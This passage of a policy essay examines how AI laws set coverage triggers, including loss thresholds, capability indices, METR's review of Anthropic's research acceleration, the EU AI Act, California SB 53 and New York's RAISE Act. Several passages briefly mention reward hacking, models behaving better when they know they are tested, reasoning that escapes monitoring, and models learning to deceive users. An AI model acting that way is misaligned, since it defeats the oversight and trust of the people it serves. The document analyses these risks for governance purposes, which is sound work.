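But companies cannot yet compare their figures. Suppose a model's prediction errors on a page of text add up to 400. If the company's software divides the page into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 1.6, but if it divides the page into 200 longer tokens, the loss per token is 2.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this problem, but companies also test on different texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a common set of texts for all companies to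 use.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December, in the same article that discussed Claude's training compute, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show how much this matters:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
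| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026). A low loss is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is capable, but a law should never exempt a model because its loss is high.

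The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that more advanced capabilities would come from larger-scale pretraining. A loss threshold would rely on the same assumption, though it would use a better measure.

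The second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse and would have little reason not to, because customers do not pay for low loss. It could change how training ends, add a second training goal, or test on text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but worry that companies could also have legitimate reasons for some changes, such as training for a different objective.

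Kaplan argues that a company could lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, only by selling a worse product or by lying. AISI's results suggest this is too optimistic. A company that stops its agent after 1 million tokens in testing can truthfully report a low score, then sell the same agent to customers who let it run for 50 million. The index is hard to manipulate only if someone other than the company sets the test conditions.

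The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. To support the objection, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training together. From the smallest model to the largest, their scores for misaligned behaviour were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better.

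This evidence is thin. The four models differ in size, and nobody varied the amount of reinforcement learning to measure its effect. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was observed. Kaplan acknowledges this, and also a risk in the opposite direction. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. In any case, the objection is stronger against a ban than against a trigger, because a company has much less reason to change how it trains a model if crossing the line only means having to run some tests.

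Larsen and colleagues still favour OpenAI's proposal because they think an incomplete standard can develop into a better one. They worry most that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, and could then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic and METR have read the evidence differently, even though the threshold should be easy to apply for a company that wrote it, holds all the data and has no penalty to fear.

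In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

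METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Whether this meets a factor of two depends on what one measures.

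| Measure of the speed-up | Estimate | At least two? |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster staff feel they work with the best internal model | About 12 | Yes |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Just short |
| Growth in AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Unclear |
| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | Unclear |
| Growth when models from all developers count | 1.4 | No |
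| Part of the 1.9 that is due to AI | About 1.7 | No |

The last row uses METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and assumes that the causes add up (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR calls that share substantially uncertain. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which is about a change of method.

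Lorica (2026) asks in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A statute that used the phrase would have to specify whether it meant faster work, faster progress, or progress that would not have happened without AI.

Outsiders were more willing than Anthropic to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official view, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

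On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, the threshold applies whether a speed-up is observed or expected, so Anthropic could accept the consequences without accepting that it had met the threshold months earlier. The date still matters, because precautions due in July would have been four months late.

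The words "or expected" are useful in a company's policy because they let the company take precautions before the measurements are conclusive. They would work less well in a statute that relied on the company's own forecast, because a developer that predicted slow progress would escape duties that a more candid competitor had to accept. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting an independent evaluator's forecast also trigger the duties.

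### Fixed and moving thresholds

Article 3(64) sets a relative threshold, which moves with the best models. Developers already use absolute thresholds, which stay at a chosen level of ability, in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, an evaluator can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

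As with compute, a fixed threshold suits dangers that begin at a particular level of ability, but someone must identify the dangerous ability in advance. A relative threshold doesn't require this, so it suits duties to look for new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the leading models.

A general index is a poor basis for an absolute threshold. A score of 150 does not show whether a model knows anything useful about pathogens. Equal gaps in score also do not mean equal gaps in ability. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A rule covering every model within ten points of the leader would therefore be less precise than it looked, because nobody could say how much ability ten points represented.

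### Who should test, and who bears the doubt

Developers know their models best but also have the most to gain from a low score. METR's experience suggests that outsiders can do much of the assessment if they have access, but that the company should not decide what they may reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, though Brinsa notes that it had not asked to.

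Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be sound for competitors, but it does not apply to a regulator bound by confidentiality. A law could let officials read everything and the public see a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. That would be a good arrangement if the regulator chose the evaluators and set the test conditions, since a company that chose its own evaluators would have reason to pick lenient ones.

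Even a well-run test often gives an unclear result. Suppose a law covers any model that raises novices' success rate in a simulated weapons task by at least 10 percentage points. In a trial, 12 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The measured increase is 8 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18, so the model may have no effect or may be far above the threshold. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 11, which still includes the threshold.

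If the regulator has to prove that the model is above the threshold, both trials favor the developer, and a smaller one would favor it even more. If the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, neither trial provides enough evidence, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof, at least where the consequence is further testing, better security or limits on use. It is fairer to require stronger evidence of danger before a government bans a model outright.

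Putting the burden of proof on the developer matters even when the developer turns out to be right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the company's model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reached that view only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Anthropic's staff survey was weak, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Under this rule, a regulator would have sent the report back and required better evidence, even though the conclusion was probably correct.

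A regulator can apply the same principle to AISI's curves. If an agent runs out of tokens while its score is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. The regulator should therefore not clear a model that scores below the threshold until the tester has raised the token limit and retested it.

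## Use and developer size as triggers

Compute thresholds and capability tests depend on properties of the model. A law can also apply based on how people use a system or how large its developer is. These triggers do not depend on how autonomous or general the system is, or on whether it is conscious, although the EU's version still requires the product to be an AI system.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

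A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Article 6(2) covers a system whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Each area contains specific uses. Employment, for example, includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and making decisions on promotion or dismissal.

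A list of uses closely matches this kind of harm. A lender's old regression model and a new language model can refuse the same applicant, and the Act puts both in the same category. A provider can also tell which category its planned system falls into before writing any code.

The provider determines the intended purpose, and a vague one, such as "to help teams work with documents", is hard to check. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) recommends that providers state the purpose in more precise and testable terms. A hiring tool's purpose might be "to rank English-language applications for warehouse jobs, for a recruiter who reads all of them". An inspector could compare that with how a customer uses the tool.

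### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. The examples below are for hiring software.

| Condition | Clear example | Product that might stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Puts CVs into a common format | Extracts "years of relevant experience" from each CV |
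| Improves the result of work a person has finished | Corrects the grammar of a rejection letter | Rewrites a recruiter's notes so that they justify the decision |
| Detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement | Warns that a recruiter has begun rejecting far more women | Suggests which decisions to reverse |
| Prepares for an assessment | Translates certificates | Summarises each application in three lines |

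The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work, so a tool that ranks candidates is always high-risk. Tools that influence a decision without producing a score, like most of those in the last column, are harder to classify.

No official has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database, and an authority can later fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In a recital to the European Union's 2026 amendment, legislators called registration crucial for public accountability but said they wanted to simplify it. They deleted two items from the database entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. A rejected applicant can still look up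 which condition a provider relies on, but not its reasons. The deletion spares providers too little work to justify this loss, because they have to write the reasons down anyway.

### The postponed deadlines

The rules for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The delay came from the duties rather than the trigger, since the list of uses was ready in 2024.

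Under the amended Article 111, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model to private employers with no high-risk duties, while a competitor that starts a day later has to comply. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

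This gives vendors a reason to argue that an updated product is still the old one. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists it is the same system, but many of the clinicians think it is a different one. Ferrario asks when an update requires a new assessment, but the outcome of the same dispute will also determine how long older products stay exempt.

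### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. The Center for Data Innovation groups them with Colorado's statute as rules that govern how people use a system rather than how developers build it. California's rules cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A spreadsheet is outside the rules as long as it does not replace a human decision, a distinction that might have helped New York City's task force.

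Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to reject 80 of 100 applicants, nobody checks the results, and the chatbot's manual does not mention hiring. In California, the manual does not affect the employer's duties, which depend on what the employer did. In the EU, the chatbot's provider can say that it never intended this use, and the high-risk duties may fall on the employer.

Now suppose the employer buys a tool made for ranking applicants, and a recruiter makes every decision. California's rules do not apply if the recruiter understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The EU's list still covers the tool. An employer could therefore avoid California's rules by adding such a reviewer, while a developer could avoid the EU's by putting a disclaimer in the manual.

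The EU requires the provider to assess a product before selling it, while California's duties begin only when a business uses the product on real people. California's rules also have a size test, since they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with personal information on at least 100,000 people or households. A small landlord who screens tenants with software is usually exempt.

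### Disclaimed purposes, missing uses and internal models

A customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access. The 2026 amendment added fines for refusing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave a school or employer responsible for a system that it cannot document.

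The same amendment contains a trigger that is much harder to disclaim. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Selling a system is banned if generating such material is its intended purpose. Selling it is also banned if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards, so the seller of an image generator cannot avoid the ban by writing "not for nude images" in its terms.

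A foreseeability test would be harder to apply to hiring. Almost any capable chatbot can rank CVs if someone asks, so all of them might count as high-risk hiring tools. A provider can block sexual images of real people with little effect on honest customers, but blocking all questions about CVs would also stop applicants from getting help with their own.

Lists also omit some uses. Annex III includes creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance, but does not name tenant screening, which California covers. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Tenant screening might fit under essential services, but a companion chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it does not obviously fit any of the eight areas.

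The Act may also fail to cover a model that its developer never releases. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so the Act covers a laboratory that screens job applicants with AI. It probably doesn't cover a model that only helps the laboratory's researchers, because nobody outside receives the model and AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's recitals narrow this gap by treating some internal models as placed on the market, for example if they are essential to a service for customers. It is unclear whether that includes a model that designs the next commercial model.

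### The case for regulating the company

Some dangers do not come from any particular model or use. A developer may guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan conclude from such examples that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover large developers as companies.

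Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on a comparison between banks and drug companies. Once a pill has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators approve each drug separately. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new weaknesses in them.

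Models can also be more dangerous when combined. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a powerful autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains such information. A law that only requires each model to be assessed separately could miss the risk of connecting them.

A law that regulates companies rather than models does not have to define what counts as a new model. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, and the developer's own framework describes what "substantially" means. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any of its systems. They point out that a trigger based on dangerous properties gives developers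 a reason not to look for those properties. A company covered because of its size does not become exempt by leaving its models untested.

They are less convincing on what regulators should do about uses. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer who posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees it. That is a good objection to the bill's definition of a decision, but a narrower list of uses would avoid it. Their point about timing is stronger. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect the deception and may be the ones deceived.

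### Spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this trigger to need less updating than a compute threshold, because leading companies change more slowly than leading models. It would also spare startups. By their count, five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, so it would be fairly obvious if one tried to hide.

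Total spending is hard to disguise, since accountants audit it and chip suppliers keep invoices, but it is difficult to decide which spending counts. The sample wording covers work on "advanced" models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and to reason roughly as well as a typical human. The definition of the budget therefore relies on generality and human-level intelligence, two of the properties that a company-based law was supposed to avoid.

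Dean and Larsen (2026) met a similar problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* when they designed a way to audit how AI companies divide their computing between improving models and other work. They concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. In their example of a disclosure, such research takes 64% of a company's compute. If a company spends $1.6 billion a year on compute and a law counts only that share, the total is $1.024 billion, just above the threshold. If the company relabels two percentage points as safety work, the total falls below the threshold, to $992 million. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which is still too large to settle this case.

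A law could avoid the problem by counting everything a company spends on AI compute, including the cost of serving customers. It would also cover some companies that run other people's models but don't train any, so it would need a second condition to exclude them.

### The $500 million revenue test

California's legislators used revenue instead. According to the California Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's compute threshold so that the bill would not overburden smaller startups. Later amendments raised the figure to $500 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The final text, reproduced by AGORA, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

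Most of the law's requirements apply only if the model is above the compute threshold and the company is above the revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The basic disclosures are an exception and apply even before a developer has any revenue, according to Lawfare.

New York first measured developer size by spending, then switched to revenue. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026.

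| Provision | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or distilled from a frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Over $5 million of compute on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required |
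| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the original cost tests were quite specific, so the wish to match California explains the new definitions better than her complaint does.

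Removing the $100 million floor widens the law slightly, because a training run above 10^26 operations can now cost less than that. Replacing the spending test with a revenue test narrows it by more. A startup that has raised $3 billion from investors and spent $800 million training frontier models, but sells nothing yet, would have been a large developer under the original act but is not one now. It must still publish a basic report when it releases a model, and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows fines only against large frontier developers, so the startup could ignore both duties at little risk.

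Both states can still change which companies they cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own precautions and officials check the companies' claims about them. If evidence is the aim, revenue is an odd way to choose companies, because the startup in the example could teach officials more about new risks than a profitable company whose only frontier model is two years old.

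SB 53 gives the state a way to correct this. Each year, the Department of Technology must review whether the definition of a large frontier developer still fits "well-resourced" developers. A company with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced even if it sells little, so the department could recommend counting money raised or spent as well as revenue.

### Splitting, affiliates and late coverage

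A company might try to escape a size test by splitting up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as treating firms under common control as one. California and New York both add up the revenue of companies when one controls the other or they have the same owner, so a company cannot escape the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

Control is narrower than influence. If a cloud company with $300 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips but does not control it, the law does not add the cloud company's revenue to the laboratory's.

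A corporate group might also divide the training among its companies. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who used more than 10^26 operations on a model. The two companies exceeded that together, but neither did so itself. New York's law defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would probably cover both. SB 53 has no such definition, so a court would have to decide whether to treat the two as one.

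A revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. It could release several frontier models in 2027 without publishing a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids most of this delay by including planned spending. A legislature that prefers revenue could multiply the most recent three months' revenue by four, though this could misstate the annual revenue of seasonal businesses.

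### Three cases

The three examples below are invented. The hiring tool comes from a company with 30 employees. The unreleased model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and belongs to a company with $10 billion in revenue. The open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes from a company with $20 million in revenue that distilled it using 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Product | EU high-risk list | California's automated-decision rules | SB 53's large-developer duties |
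|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Covered | Cover an employer that lets the tool decide | Do not apply |
| Unreleased frontier model | Outside, if used only for AI research | Do not apply to research | Apply |
| Capable open-weight model | Outside, unless someone adapts it to a listed use | Cover only a business that decides about people with it | Do not apply |

Use is the better trigger for **the hiring tool**. A company of 30 people can sell software that screens a million applicants, and bias in that software does as much damage as bias in a larger company's product. The EU therefore adjusts the duties for company size but doesn't remove them. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and face lower maximum fines.

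The unreleased model shows the advantage of regulating the company. SB 53 applies from the start of training, and the developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York will require a large developer to register before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The public will learn little, because both states keep the summaries confidential and the report on an individual model is not due until release. Coverage also depends on compute, so neither law would apply if the same company had used 8 × 10^25 operations and had no other frontier model. A law based only on the company's size would still apply.

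Neither kind of trigger covers **the open-weight model** if it can help someone attack a power grid. Its developer has not named any use on the EU's list, and an attacker who is breaking the criminal law will not file an impact assessment. The developer is also far too small for the revenue test. Even New York's original act would not have covered it, despite the clause on distillation, because the act's duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The banking comparison fails here too, because the model is more like a pill that has left the factory. Once other people have copied the parameters, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

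California's legislature anticipated such a model, writing into SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer either. They suggest that a second company-based regime might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number of them could build such models, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. They also recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help whatever model an attacker used.

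## Drafting a clause that combines triggers and can be updated

No single trigger suits every harm, so most laws will need at least two: one that is easy to apply, to identify the companies and products worth examining, and a more careful one to determine their duties. A drafter can work in six steps: name the harm, choose the first filter, choose the test that sets the duties, decide who has to prove what, close the obvious loopholes, and give someone the power to update the clause. The EU AI Act's tier for models with systemic risk is the fullest working example, because it has a legal tool for nearly every step.

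### Name the harm

A drafter should be able to write in one sentence who gets hurt and how. The drafter can test a clause against "Employers reject qualified applicants because of a biased score," but not against "AI is unsafe," which is too vague.

The main choice is whether to cover several harms in one law. A single law is easier for companies to find and follow, but different harms rarely share a trigger. As the Center for Data Innovation notes, the American frontier laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The EU's code of practice limits systemic risk to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither definition includes discrimination, so a law covering both discrimination and catastrophes needs a separate trigger for each.

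The drafter must also decide whether to state in the statute which harm the law is meant to prevent. A precise statement of purpose helps a court that wants to close a gap in the law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union did for credit scores. If the statement is vague, each side can quote it in support of its own reading.

### Choose a cheap first filter

The first filter only has to find candidates, so it can be crude, as long as a company can apply it in an afternoon and it leans towards covering too much.

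For decisions about people, the best filter is a list of uses, and it should apply to all software, not only to "AI systems". White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) compares two tools that send incoming emails to the right department. One looks for keywords in the subject line and is probably not an AI system. The other works out from context whether an email is a complaint or an order, and is more likely to be one. The law firm adds that the boundary is still difficult to draw, even with the Commission's guidelines. Yet either tool can lose the same complaint. "Software" covers far more products than "AI system", but the list of uses excludes nearly all of them.

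For catastrophes, the candidate triggers are training compute and the developer's spending or revenue. Developers know their compute before they start training, while a spending test also covers companies whose methods are unusually efficient. A legislature can use both, preferably joined by "or", so that a company can't escape by getting below just one threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips for China.

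### Choose the test that sets the duties

The heavier duties need a better trigger than the filter. One option is a score on a specified test, which is predictable but goes out of date quickly and depends on how the tester runs it. Another is company size, which suits duties that mainly cost money, such as audits. The third is to let officials judge each model against a list of factors.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is such a list. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* gives the criteria as the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

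Autonomy thus returns to the law as one factor among several. The European Commission expects that, for models behind AI agents, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a decision to put them in the stricter tier, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. A contested property fits better here than in a general definition, because one official body applies it to one named model and has to defend the result, whereas thousands of companies have to apply the definition in Article 3(1) to themselves. The drawback is that developers cannot calculate in advance what officials will decide.

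### Assign the burden of proof

A legislature can make the regulator prove that a model belongs in the stricter tier, make the developer prove that it doesn't, or presume that it does and let the developer object. The EU chose a presumption, and Article 52 sets out the procedure.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25.

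1. **Notification.** The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so this notice is due before the model exists. It must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method.
2. **Rebuttal.** The developer may argue in the same notice that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to show that the model will fall short of the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about weapons may help it meet its duties, but does not take the model out of the tier.
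3. **Decision.** If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first show the developer a draft and hear its reply. The duties apply throughout. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, who must notify again if the facts change substantially.

Because the duties continue while the Commission decides, a developer gains nothing by dragging out the argument. But Article 52 has a weakness. It sets no deadline for the decision, so the developer of a mediocre model could remain under the full duties for months. Rebuttals should become easier with time, because the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a model at 1.2 × 10^25 will look less like a leading one as training runs grow.

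The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In that case the burden is on the Commission, and the duties begin only when it informs the developer. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start would presumably have to go to court.

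### How much the EU has used these powers

The Commission has been able to accept rebuttals and designate models since August 2025. By early December 2026, no confirmed designation had become public, nor had the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. Developers have very probably sent notifications, since Mätzler reports that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions in August. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a confidential system through which developers file rebuttals, so the Commission could have decided some without outsiders knowing.

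The threshold has not moved either. The text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

The lack of designations may mean only that every model of concern was already above the threshold, which is plausible at 10^25. But the process for finding exceptions is also new. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

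### Add wording against avoidance

Three provisions deal with the cheapest ways round a clause. A drafter could adapt the following wording.

> **Affiliates.** Persons under common control count as one person, and so do persons who train a model together under an agreement.
>
> **Nominal review.** A person does not count as having made or reviewed a decision if they lacked the authority, the evidence or the time to reach a different one.
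>
> **Derived models.** A model is derived from another if its developer started from the other model's parameters, or trained it mainly on outputs the other model generated for that purpose.

The affiliates provision stops a corporate group from dividing a training run between two subsidiaries. It would also cover two universities that train a model together, which is acceptable if their only duty is to notify.

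The provision on nominal review targets what Yew and colleagues call human veneers. It can't be enforced without evidence, so the law should require companies to record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software. Neither figure is conclusive, but if someone approves 400 refusals in an hour, or one every nine seconds, a judge won't need an expert to see that the review was nominal.

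Derived models are the hardest to define. The definition includes the words "generated for that purpose" because ordinary web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, and without those words almost every new model might count as derived. The definition also covers harmless products, such as a phone keyboard that a company distilled from its largest model, so derived models should be able to leave the stricter tier by showing a low score.

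The European Commission's guidelines count only some of the compute behind derived models. A developer that merges several models must add up the compute used to train all of them, and one that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a developer can leave out the compute behind a distilled model's parent and any compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer just above the threshold could therefore publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to make it. Few would want to give that data to competitors, but the exception for public data has no obvious safety rationale. The Commission made it because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell from other public data, but a developer doesn't have that difficulty with data it generated itself.

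A legislature could add a general rule that the regulator may ignore any change made mainly to escape the law if the harm stays the same. This would cover evasions that nobody has thought of yet, but it would also make it harder for an honest company to know whether the law applies to it. A fair compromise is to apply the rule only from the day the regulator notifies the company, with no fine for the period before.

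### Set the updating power

Someone has to be able to change the numbers, and the existing models differ in who that is.

| Model | Who can change the trigger | Timetable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | The Commission, by delegated act | "When necessary" | No date by which it must act |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, on a department's advice | Advice every year from 2027 | Good advice may produce no bill |
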